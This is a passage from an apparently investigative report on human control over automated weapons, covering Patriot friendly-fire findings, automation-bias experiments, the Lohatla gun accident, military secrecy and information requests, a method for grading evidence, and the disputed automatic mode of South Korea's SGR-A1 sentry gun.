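The board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none did any damage. Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot engaged 11 targets, which matches the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported and called unacceptable. The same two errors amount to about one per 20,000 coalition flights. The 18% matters more for supervision because it is based on the targets that crews or computers actually fired at.

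The board's explanation was that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied".

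Many of the remedies lay outside the battery. The board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing data between air defences and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. It also wanted crews to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Adding an approve button would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down already had one.

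### Friendly fire since 2024

More recent incidents with other kinds of weapon have had overlapping causes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets within about a minute, hitting one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missing the other. The Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and attributed it to miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

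No official finding published by early December 2026 attributes the loss of a US aircraft that year to friendly ground-based air defences. The closest case occurred in March, when three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait and all six crew members survived, but it should not be counted as evidence about stationary weapons. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. In late September, the public record still did not fully explain the mistaken identification, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

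Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that another American aircraft hit the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The Pentagon then announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so anyone searching official records will need to use both terms.

A counter-drone laser is a better comparison. In late February 2026, US forces in Texas used one to destroy a Customs and Border Protection drone. The agency had not told the Pentagon that it was flying there, according to DroneXL (2026). Two weeks earlier, the same laser system had shot down metallic balloons. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate, Reuters (2026) reported. A careful operator with a good enough picture might have recognised a balloon, but could not have told from the console who owned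 an unannounced drone. A site with a counter-drone gun therefore needs a current list of friendly flights and someone whose job is to obtain it.

### Automation bias in experiments

Patriot's crews had learned to trust the software, but people also defer to machines without such training. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments on it with about 560 people. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or friendly, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%, no better than guessing.

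The markings had disappeared by the time the robot gave its recommendation, so relying on it was not foolish. An operator who still has a live picture should do better, which is a good reason to keep the picture on the screen until the weapon fires.

A trial in medicine suggests that training does not remove automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. After adjustment, the second group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower. The physicians could consult other sources and had over an hour for the six cases, far more time than a gun crew gets.

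A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off as experience grew. A soldier who has just finished a short course on a new gun may well be among those who rely on it too much.

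None of these experiments tested gun crews, so their percentages are not estimates of how often an operator would approve a bad shot. They do justify designing the console to counter the bias. It could show the camera picture first, ask the operator whether it shows a person, vehicle or animal, and only then reveal the computer's label. This adds a few seconds, which the operator has when the target is someone on foot but not when it is a jet drone. Drills, with the firing circuit open, should include alerts with false labels so that crews practise rejecting them.

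Too little trust is also dangerous. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that operators can trust the system too much or too little, and expects AI to make both errors worse. At a site where about nine alarms in ten are false, an operator may get used to dismissing them and miss a real intruder. Displays that explain the computer's reasoning might help, but Puscas cautions that they also make the operator's task more complex.

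### Whether missile defence leaves operators a real role

Bode and Watts (2021) see the Patriot shootdowns as part of a wider pattern. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, they examined 28 air defence systems and several well-known failures, including the US Navy's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people. They argue that decades of automation have reduced operators to a minimal role while leaving them responsible for catching the machine's mistakes. They consider human control meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can scrutinise the system's decisions.

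This conclusion matters beyond air defence because governments cite these systems as examples of acceptable human control. If operators have little influence, existing practice sets a low standard for newer weapons, including guns that fire at people.

Defenders of automation can reply that missile defence would not work without it. Patriot's nine engagements support this, and the Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks need a largely automatic design. Even some campaigners against autonomous weapons regard air defences as a lesser concern. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023) gives three reasons: the weapons stay in one place, their users are nearby, and the weapons use a simple description of a target. An operator can therefore predict roughly where they will fire and at what.

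The battery that shot down the Tornado met all three conditions fairly well, but they did not prevent the shootdown. The crew was close to the launcher, but this did not help because they depended on a radar screen at 2:48 in the morning. The description of an anti-radiation missile was simple, but a descending aircraft also matched it.

The reply is correct about the moment of firing when a missile leaves only seconds to respond. It does not excuse the Tornado shootdown, because the crew had a minute, and loading the missing codes or connecting the battery to its headquarters would not have delayed a shot at a real missile. Tighter classification rules might miss an unfamiliar weapon, but an army can weigh that trade-off before the battle.

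Bode and Watts study famous failures, so their evidence can show how operators lose control but not how often. Their strongest point is that armies should not say that a person controls each shot when that person has no time to judge it. In such cases, as with the land-based Phalanx, the commander who activates the weapon has the real control.

Human judgement can also fail. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. The paper argues that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitudes or the open ocean, but cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. Friendly aircraft crowded the skies over Iraq in 2003, so an exemption for all use in the air would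 be too broad.

Ramos also thinks that an AI system able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan. A gun's console could flag them too, giving the operator a reason for doubt, which is more useful than a confidence score. For the Tornado, it might have displayed "no identification signal, but speed and height match a returning aircraft" beside the missile symbol, since the aircraft was following the published procedure for its return.

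### The authority to stop

An operator who doubts the computer must also be free to act on that doubt. The depot's rules let the operator stop the gun or select a safer mode without asking anyone, but an operator who stops the gun can be blamed personally if the drone turns out to be armed, because investigators will find a name beside the stop command. The operator is less exposed to blame if the gun fires on the guards' own drone, because the log will record that everyone followed procedure.

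The commander can reduce this imbalance with a written rule that nobody will be punished for stopping the weapon in good faith, and by reviewing bad shots as closely as missed targets. Drills can test whether the rule works, for example by having a senior officer telephone a junior operator and urge them to fire at someone the camera shows is a farmer. If the operator fires, the site lacks human control, however good its cameras are.

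A stop command must also reach the gun. A remote operator and a guard beside the mount should each be able to send one without relying on the computer that controls automatic fire, because that computer may be the part that has failed.

### The Lohatla accident

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to intervene. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly, sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines. ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software glitch. It also quoted Richard Young, who suspected software failures and a lack of safeguards, and who headed a defence company that had worked on air defence upgrades.

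The defence minister gave a quite different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. The gun on the far right stopped working and technicians repaired it. When it resumed, it swung left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns in under a second.

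In January 2008 the minister announced that a military inquiry had found a mechanical cause. A connection between the selector lever for the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), a pin had also failed on a similar gun abroad, and the manufacturer had not reported it to South Africa. The inquiry and the police ruled out both software and human negligence as causes, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008).

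The findings are much better evidence than the first press reports, which appeared before anyone had examined the gun, so Lohatla should not count as a case of an autonomous weapon choosing its own targets. Some details remain uncertain. Engelbrecht describes a burst of eight shells in two seconds. A week before the announcement, the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) noted that the army had completed the inquiry report but not released it.

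On either count, nobody at a console could have recognised the fault and stopped the burst. The manual setting did not help either, because a broken part could still move the gun. After the inquiry, Young maintained that there had been negligence, because the available information suggested that nobody had fitted end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc. The inquiry's finding of a mechanical fault makes that criticism more relevant, because end-stops work whether the fault is in a pin or in software. They have to be strong. Young recalled earlier trials in which a gun of this kind knocked down the steel poles engineers had put up to contain it. Young explained that proper end-stops also disconnect the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems, so the gun loses the power to keep turning.

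## Investigating from outside

Inspectors at Lohatla could take the guns apart, but journalists, lawyers and campaigners who want to know whether a human controlled a weapon usually cannot get near it. They have to work from what armed forces, manufacturers and witnesses make available. Some of the missing information must stay secret for the weapon to work, but much of it could be released. Even when an army refuses to answer part of a question, investigators can often settle another part by sorting the evidence carefully.

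### Classified settings and rules of engagement

In 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. Sailors and relatives of the dead sued General Dynamics and other contractors, claiming that defects in the Phalanx gun, which also defends bases on land, had caused the deaths and injuries. The US government intervened and invoked the state secrets privilege. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) describes this as a doctrine that protects sensitive national security information from disclosure in civil cases.

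In *Lawrence Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992), the plaintiffs had gathered 2,500 pages of evidence, which they said was all public, including affidavits from the ship's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The Fifth Circuit judges accepted that this was substantial evidence of problems, or even wrongdoing, in the production and testing of the Phalanx gun, but they upheld the dismissal. To prove a defect, the plaintiffs had to show what Phalanx should have done against those missiles in those circumstances, and only classified data could show that. The judges also feared that witnesses would accidentally reveal secrets under cross-examination. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, an earlier Second Circuit case over the same attack, the state secrets privilege covered the ship's rules of engagement as well as its weapons.

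A family suing over a shepherd killed by a sentry gun would need the same kinds of evidence: the target description, the operating mode and the rules for firing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that civil law makes it hard to hold programmers and developers responsible for autonomous weapons. Secrecy can end a case before a court considers whether they are liable.

### Refusals and delays

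British freedom-of-information law gives a ministry 20 working days to answer a request. An applicant who is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Information from or about the intelligence agencies and special forces is exempt regardless of the public interest. The exemptions for defence and international relations apply only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure.

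The First-tier Tribunal's *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024) shows how long an information request can take. In October 2018 Gibbons asked the Ministry of Defence for its 2015 targeting policy. The ministry took more than three months to refuse. It released a redacted copy a year after the request, once the Information Commissioner's Office was investigating, so a complaint can be worth making even if the applicant expects to lose. The tribunal heard the appeal in May 2021 and dismissed it in January 2024. It heard part of the evidence in a closed session. Gibbons could submit questions for that session but received only a short summary of the answers.

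Some requests get no answer within the deadline. According to the ICO's *Ministry of Defence (Central Government)* (2021), the ministry missed the deadline for a request about Sky Sabre and Land Ceptor, which are British land-based air defences. The ICO gave the ministry another 35 days.

A ministry may also refuse to say whether it has any information. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026), the regulator upheld such a refusal, on grounds of international relations, about the alleged deployment of anti-drone technology at US air bases in Britain. If a ministry refused only when it held information, each refusal would reveal that the information existed. It therefore has to refuse whether or not it holds any, so a refusal is not a sign that the weapon is there.

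### Legal reviews and manufacturers

Outsiders can find out who reviews British weapons but not what the reviewers conclude. In *Autonomous Weapons*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, Goldie (2022) confirmed that serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre conduct the reviews. A House of Lords committee later asked the government to show Parliament that it could review AI-enabled weapons effectively, with thresholds that would trigger a new review. The UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) described an iterative process in which a weapon is reviewed again if an update materially changes it, but set no threshold.

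Legal advice also has its own exemption. In the ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2023), a case about a British drone strike in Syria, the ministry cited legal privilege as well as national security, defence and international relations. An applicant may do better to ask whether a review took place, when, and for which software version than to ask for the review itself.

Manufacturers have commercial secrets too. The Lords committee noted that where a third party supplies an AI model, its training data may not be available for inspection, so the army may not know what shaped the software. Companies also choose their words carefully. After the Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's design as too automatic, a spokesman for its manufacturer, Raytheon, told SpaceNews that the board's report validated that the system had performed as designed, which didn't answer the criticism. He declined to comment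 further.

### Closed sites and missing traces

Armies usually close off the area around a fixed gun, and outsiders face further limits at the Korean border, in Gaza and near the front in Ukraine. A reporter admitted by the army can see what documents leave out. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery during the 2003 Iraq war, described in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) screens that showed nonexistent ballistic missiles and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. His account is good evidence about that battery, but not about the roughly 59 others in the war.

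Estimates of civilian deaths can differ greatly when independent observers can't reach the site. In 2010, Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote that reports of civilian deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan ranged from about 20, according to anonymous US officials, to many hundreds. In a passage reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he called the strikes' accuracy "impossible for outsiders to verify".

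Even with free access to the site, investigators could not tell whether a human approved a shot, because the gun, the bullets and the wounds are the same either way. Bullet holes can show where the gun stood and roughly how many rounds it fired. Timing is weak evidence. If a witness films someone stepping out from behind a wall and the gun fires half a second later, automatic fire is plausible, but the operator may have been following that person on another camera for several minutes. The Defense Science Board had access to classified material on the Patriot incidents and still reported that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Investigators normally need the weapon's records or testimony from the people at the console to establish who decided to fire.

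### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for secrecy is that an enemy who knows how a weapon works can get past it. The judges in the Gibbons case read the withheld parts of the targeting policy and found that these parts described detailed procedures still in use. Publishing them would put soldiers' lives at risk and let an enemy predict what British forces would do, avoid it, and adapt.

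The argument is even stronger for a fixed gun, because it cannot move after an attacker learns its weaknesses. An attacker who knows that the depot's gun ignores anything under half a metre high will crawl. One who knows that the gun cannot turn towards the village will approach from there, endangering the people who live in it.

Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), defence researcher Josh Wallin warned of this "aggregate" effect. A site's electricity bills, staff rota and spare-parts orders might together reveal how many guns are working at night. Secrets may also belong to an ally. The United States asked Britain to redact American material in the targeting policy, and the ICO (2026) let the ministry withhold a NATO directive on targeting to protect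 relations with an international organisation.

Finally, a military may benefit from uncertainty about its weapons. Drone Wars, a British campaign group, asked the UK Ministry of Defence only for the total number of flights by its Reaper armed drones and the broad region where they flew. In the resulting case, the ministry argued that future missions depended partly on "a greater degree of ambiguity" about how it used the aircraft, according to the group's *Tribunal upholds MoD refusal to disclose details of UK Reaper drone missions* (2023). An army with sentry guns could similarly want intruders to believe that the guns fire by themselves, whether or not they do.

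These arguments justify protecting particular facts, but officials apply them more broadly. In an August 2026 notice, the Pentagon acknowledged frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages, as Lawrence reports. In January 2023 the British ministry stopped releasing statistics on air missions that it had given Drone Wars since 2010. When the ICO asked what harm the earlier releases had done, the ministry replied that it could not directly link them to harm to British forces in their current operations. It added, reasonably, that they had revealed details that could matter against a more sophisticated enemy. But its witness also told the tribunal that the issue was not the specific information and that "a line in the sand had to be drawn somewhere", reasoning that could justify keeping almost any fact secret.

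In the Phalanx case, the US government even argued that officials could do damage by confirming facts already public. The judges ruled in its favour on other grounds, but said this argument had "a troubling sweep".

### What does not need to be secret

A practical test is whether a fact would help someone attack the site. Applied to a sentry gun, it gives roughly this division:

| Information | What an attacker gains | Reasonable treatment |
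|---|---|---|
| Sectors, blocked arcs, detection thresholds, response to a lost link | A way past the gun | Secret while the gun is in service |
| Current mode, hours of operation, number of operators | A good time to attack | Secret at the time, open to inspectors later |
| Whether the army has authorised automatic fire at people | Some help with planning | Public |
| How many people the gun has killed or injured | Very little, after a short delay | Public |
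| Whether an inquiry took place, and what it concluded | Nothing, without the technical details | Public |

The hardest of these is whether the army has authorised automatic fire at people. An enemy who knows that a human must approve every shot may send decoys to overload the operator. But a competent attacker would plan for that possibility anyway, and would still not know how many operators were on duty. The disadvantage of disclosure is therefore small, and the people who live and work near the gun have a strong interest in knowing, because uncertainty that may deter intruders also keeps farmers off their fields.

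The existence of an automatic mode is often already public. A psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s described its automatic and semi-automatic modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. The Army's manual had described them 30 years earlier.

There are precedents for publishing the other facts too. The Defense Science Board disclosed the deaths caused by Patriot while the full report stayed classified. DOT&E reported that a later Patriot upgrade did better against some threats and worse against others, but named those threats only in a classified report. Britain disclosed that an inquiry into a March 2011 air strike in Afghanistan had found that the crew followed the rules of engagement. A tribunal let it keep other information secret, according to The Independent's *UK use of drones in Afghanistan remains under wraps after disclosure campaign*.

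### Grading a claim

An investigator can work through a claim in five steps:

1. State the claim in a sentence that could turn out to be false, naming the weapon, place and period.
2. Decide whether it concerns capability, configuration or use. If it mixes them, split it.
3. List the sources, and note how each person behind them could know.
4. Trace repeated reports to their origin, and count origins instead of reports.
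5. Grade each part of the claim separately.

Four grades are enough to rate the evidence for a claim. A claim is *established* if two independent origins with direct knowledge agree, or if an official record matches separate physical evidence. It is *probable* if one origin has direct knowledge and nothing serious contradicts it. It is only *asserted* if the origin has no direct knowledge or has a strong interest in being believed. It is *open* if good sources conflict or none exist.

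The third step depends on the type of source:

| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure | The capability a company offers for sale | Whether it works, and how buyers set it |
| Tender | What an army asked for, including modes | What the supplier delivered |
| Budget | That the army planned to pay for the weapon, and sometimes how many | How the army set or used it |
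| Parliamentary answer | The government's stated policy on that date | Practice at a particular site |
| Official video | That the weapon fired on one occasion, if the footage is genuine | Who approved the shot, unless the console is visible |
| Operator's testimony | Settings and use at one site while the operator served there | Other sites and later software |
| Leak | What the document records, if it is authentic | What the leaker left out |
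| Court file | Sworn evidence, admissions and the judges' findings | Anything heard in closed session |
| Satellite image | Where a large weapon stood, and when | Its mode, and often its exact type |
| Witness account | Shots, injuries, warnings and approximate times | Whether a human approved the shot |

Reports on Patriot illustrate the fourth step. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* and the SpaceNews story are all based on the Defense Science Board's summary, so they count as one origin. The summary is a good source because the board had access to classified evidence. Checking it also helps correct errors. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* states that Patriot attacked friendly targets three of the 12 times it was used. The board also describes three friendly-fire incidents, but in the third a US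 aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, so the correct figure is two out of 11.

Appendices to such documents can also help an outsider request further records by name. The board's public summary, for example, lists the briefings it received, including one on an Army inspector general's investigation and another on an Air Force investigation of friendly fire.

Even an official admission may not settle a claim. In May 2018 Gavin Williamson, then the British defence secretary, told Parliament that a strike in Syria had unintentionally killed a civilian on a motorbike. Governments rarely invent such admissions, so they are normally strong evidence. But Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, and The Guardian found that the US-led coalition's casualty unit had concluded that the strike harmed no civilians. British logs of air strikes that killed militants showed none on that day. It remains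 unclear whether the strike killed a civilian.

### Five stories and one brochure

Suppose a company presents a sentry gun called the Warden at an arms fair, with a brochure that promises "fully autonomous engagement of intruders". An army is known to have bought some for its border. Five news stories follow:

1. A trade magazine quotes the brochure.
2. A newspaper cites the magazine under the headline "Border guns can kill on their own".
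3. A news agency shortens the newspaper's story and drops the word "can".
4. A foreign broadcaster reads out the agency's text over the company's promotional video.
5. A website interviews an analyst, whose only source turns out to be the broadcaster.

The claim to check is that the army's border guns fire at people without human approval. All five stories trace back to the company that sells the guns, which has a reason to exaggerate. They therefore count as one source on what the guns can do, and that part of the claim is graded "asserted". The stories are not evidence of how the army has configured or used the guns, so those questions stay open.

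Counting five copies of this brochure as five sources would be a serious mistake. If brochures like this one are wrong 30% of the time, all five copies will be wrong 30% of the time, whereas five independent sources with the same error rate would all be wrong only about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5).

The investigator then finds the army's tender, which required the supplier to disable automatic fire before delivery. A minister has also told Parliament that an operator approves every shot. Both statements come from the same ministry, so they are not independent, and neither proves how the guns are set today. The tender seems to confirm that the gun has an automatic mode, but whoever wrote it may have taken this from the brochure.

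Finally, a former operator describes a foggy night when a sergeant switched one gun to automatic and it fired at a deer. If service records confirm that the operator was posted there, this gun probably could fire by itself and did so at least once. The minister may still have described the official policy correctly. Nothing yet shows that a gun fired at a person without approval, so the original claim remains open, and the next step is to find someone else who was on duty that night.

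### Remedies

Publishing summaries of legal reviews would be the simplest reform. A useful summary would give the review's scope and any conditions the lawyers set, but leave out the weapon's thresholds and sectors. The nearest evidence that this is feasible comes from weapons testing, where DOT&E's unclassified summaries show that officials can publish findings without revealing secrets. But officials can also withdraw what they publish, as DOT&E did when it took down the links to its past reports.

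Inspectors with security clearance could check what a summary leaves out. The Defense Science Board's Patriot panel did roughly this from August 2003 to June 2004. Its summary, published in January 2005, bluntly criticised the Army's equipment and procedures. But it was the Pentagon's own advisory panel, and its members included people from General Dynamics and other defence contractors. Inspectors of sentry guns would need more independence and the right to publish a short conclusion without the army's consent.

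British tribunal judges also read secret documents and question officials. In the Gibbons case, however, they gave significant weight to the ministry's witness because of his experience, as earlier rulings encouraged. An inspector with an engineering background would be better able to dispute a claim that publishing a particular setting would endanger soldiers.

Parliamentary committees have had some success. The Lords committee received private briefings on military AI and published a critical report, insisting that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability". The UK government agreed to publish the membership and minutes of its AI ethics panel. It refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because a definition based on a system's potential could cover weapons that never act autonomously in practice. That objection would be more convincing if the ministry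 published how such weapons are configured.

At the 2024 tribunal hearing, the ministry's witness accepted the need for public oversight but said it should happen "behind closed doors" with selected members of Parliament. Drone Wars' *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain’s military programmes* calls this a serious backward step. Closed sessions are suitable for discussing sectors and thresholds but are a poor substitute for telling the public whether anyone has died.

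Casualty reporting has the longest record, with uneven results. Wilmot's *Benefit of the Doubt* reports that the United States admits the coalition against Islamic State killed at least 1,437 civilians, whereas Airwars estimates 8,000 to 13,000. The official figure may be far too low, but others can challenge it because it is public. Britain admits only the one disputed death. Airwars requested the records of that death in 2021, the ministry refused, and the ICO's *Ministry of Defence* (2022) upheld the refusal. The tribunal also sided with the ministry, in a ruling reported in January 2026. But Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* reports that the judges warned that the "absence of any published procedure at all" for handling civilian harm could undermine public confidence.

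Reporting should be easier for fixed guns than for air strikes, because the army knows where each gun can fire and can usually send someone to look. A quarterly report could state how many people were killed and injured, whether an operator approved each shot, and whether an inquiry followed. An army could falsify the record of approvals, and outsiders could not check it using witnesses or satellite images, but an inspector with security clearance could compare it with the sealed engagement log.

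## South Korea's border guns and the dispute over their automatic mode

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built for the border with North Korea. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite it as a gun that can kill without a human decision, but its maker denied that it could. The dispute has continued since 2007, partly because few outsiders can get near the border and partly because claims about the gun often confuse what it can do, how it is set up and how it is used.

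### From prototype to border trial

The South Korean government began funding the gun in 2003, and Samsung Techwin and Korea University led the work. They had prototypes by 2006. In September of that year, a deputy commerce minister, Lee Jae-hoon, presented a robot that combined surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition. The government was expected to buy 1,000 at $200,000 each for the northern border, the coast and military airfields, according to Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006).

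The main motive was a shortage of soldiers. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, suggested that the robots might let the government significantly cut the two years of military service then required of young men. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* cited falling birth rates.

Close supervision reduces the number of soldiers the gun can replace. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that each SGR-A1 needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. With three eight-hour shifts, each gun would need at least six people, or 6,000 for the planned 1,000 guns. One operator could watch several guns, but would then have less time for each alert. An army that buys sentry guns to reduce the number of soldiers it needs therefore has an incentive to reduce human control over them.

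*Humans 1, Technology 0* (StrategyPage, 2008) reports that South Korea halted plans to replace guards along parts of the border after a year-long test that ended in autumn 2007, because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean soldiers trying to cross. This is only a single report from a military news site, but it would explain the delay between 2007, when The Register had expected the guns to be in place, and June 2010, when the next documented trial began.

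That month the army installed a unit costing 400 million won (about $330,000) at a guard post in the central section of the border. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), a repost of a July 2010 dispatch from the news agency AFP, reports that a defence ministry spokesman confirmed the military was testing such robots but declined to give details. The dispatch took its other details from the South Korean agency Yonhap, which quoted an unnamed military official. Army Technology also relied on Yonhap, so the two accounts share a source.

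According to Yonhap, heat and motion detectors alerted a command centre, where an operator who could not identify an intruder through the robot's camera or audio link could order it to fire a machine gun or a grenade launcher. A human approves the fire, but the condition is worrying because failing to identify someone is not evidence that they are an enemy. A frightened defector who did not answer would also meet it. Yonhap may have shortened its description of a longer procedure. The ministry planned to place more guns along the border if the tests succeeded by the end of the year.

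### Where the guns went

Accounts of the following years conflict. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cited reports that several SGR-A1s were operational. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen listed the gun as retired and said that South Korea had never fielded it in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. They inferred this from the 1953 armistice, which prohibits weapons in the zone.

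The inference is weak, because both Koreas kept armed guard posts inside the zone for decades despite the armistice. In their next footnote, Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2010 news story headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". Loose wording may explain part of the conflict, since some press accounts put the trial guns just outside the zone's southern boundary, and a headline could describe that position as "on" the DMZ.

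Boulanin and Verbruggen also report that the South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan. They do not explain why it retired the gun. The ministry's confirmation makes the 2010 border trial probable on the four-grade scale. The number of guns and the date of their withdrawal remain unresolved. Hanwha Aerospace now owns the business that made the guns, so it may hold the design records. As of early December 2026, there was no documentation of whether the army had put any armed successor on the border.

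Independent checks are difficult. The United Nations Command, a US-led headquarters that dates from the Korean War, controls entry to the southern half of the DMZ, and the South Korean military restricts access to a further strip to the south. In 2010 officials refused to tell reporters how many guns they had installed or where. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a press picture from a 2007 demonstration in which the gun faced a soldier playing a surrendering enemy. Such a demonstration can show that the gun tracks a person, but not whether firing would have required a human decision.

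Nobody has publicly documented an SGR-A1 or a Super aEgis II, the other South Korean sentry gun, firing at a person. For guns on the border, this is some evidence that no such shooting has happened, since North Korea would probably have protested a death. It is much weaker evidence for guns inside closed bases abroad.

### The claim that the SGR-A1 can fire by itself

The best-known source for an automatic mode is *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research. It states that a soldier can fire the gun manually or that the robot can fire it "in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". An earlier passage lists "autonomous firing of its weapon" among the robot's abilities.

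Neither statement has a citation, and no title in the bibliography is about the gun, although one of the more general works may mention it. The Navy's name also gives the claim more authority than it deserves, because the Office of Naval Research paid for the study but academics wrote it, as a survey of ethics and risk. They do not report having inspected the gun. They were wrong about another weapon, the anti-aircraft gun that killed nine soldiers at Lohatla. They describe it as a malfunctioning "semi-autonomous robotic cannon", citing an article from the week after the accident. The South African inquiry had blamed a mechanical fault eight months before they last checked their web sources, in September 2008.

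The main claims about the gun are these:

| Year | Who made the claim | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Samsung, in *Popular Science* | A person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button | Maker's knowledge |
| 2007 | Myung Ho Yoo, head of Samsung's design team | A human should make the final decision to shoot | Maker's knowledge |
| 2008 | Lin and colleagues | A soldier or the robot can fire | None given |
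| 2010 | Military official, through Yonhap | The operator can order the robot to fire | Official's knowledge of the trial |
| 2010 | Huh Kwang-hak, Samsung spokesman | The robots "cannot automatically fire" | Maker's knowledge |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch | The robot can fire if a human grants the command | Photo caption, no source given |
| 2015 | Velez-Green | The gun can fire under human supervision | Yoo's remark, Lin and colleagues, press and academic reports |
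| 2017 | Boulanin and Verbruggen | The gun can only alert an operator, who then takes control | Published reports |

Velez-Green reads Yoo's remark that a human "should" decide as a hint that the robot is able to decide by itself. But an engineer could equally use "should" to explain why the team had built the gun to need a human. Velez-Green also lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the BBC and several other outlets as confirming the automatic mode, but does not describe any of them as having seen the gun fire by itself, and concedes that "we cannot be sure" the mode exists. Some of these sources may have copied the claim from one another.

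Samsung's denial isn't strong evidence on its own either, because the company would probably have denied the automatic mode whether or not it existed. Velez-Green notes that Samsung and the government could hardly have admitted to such a mode after the bad press about killer robots on the border.

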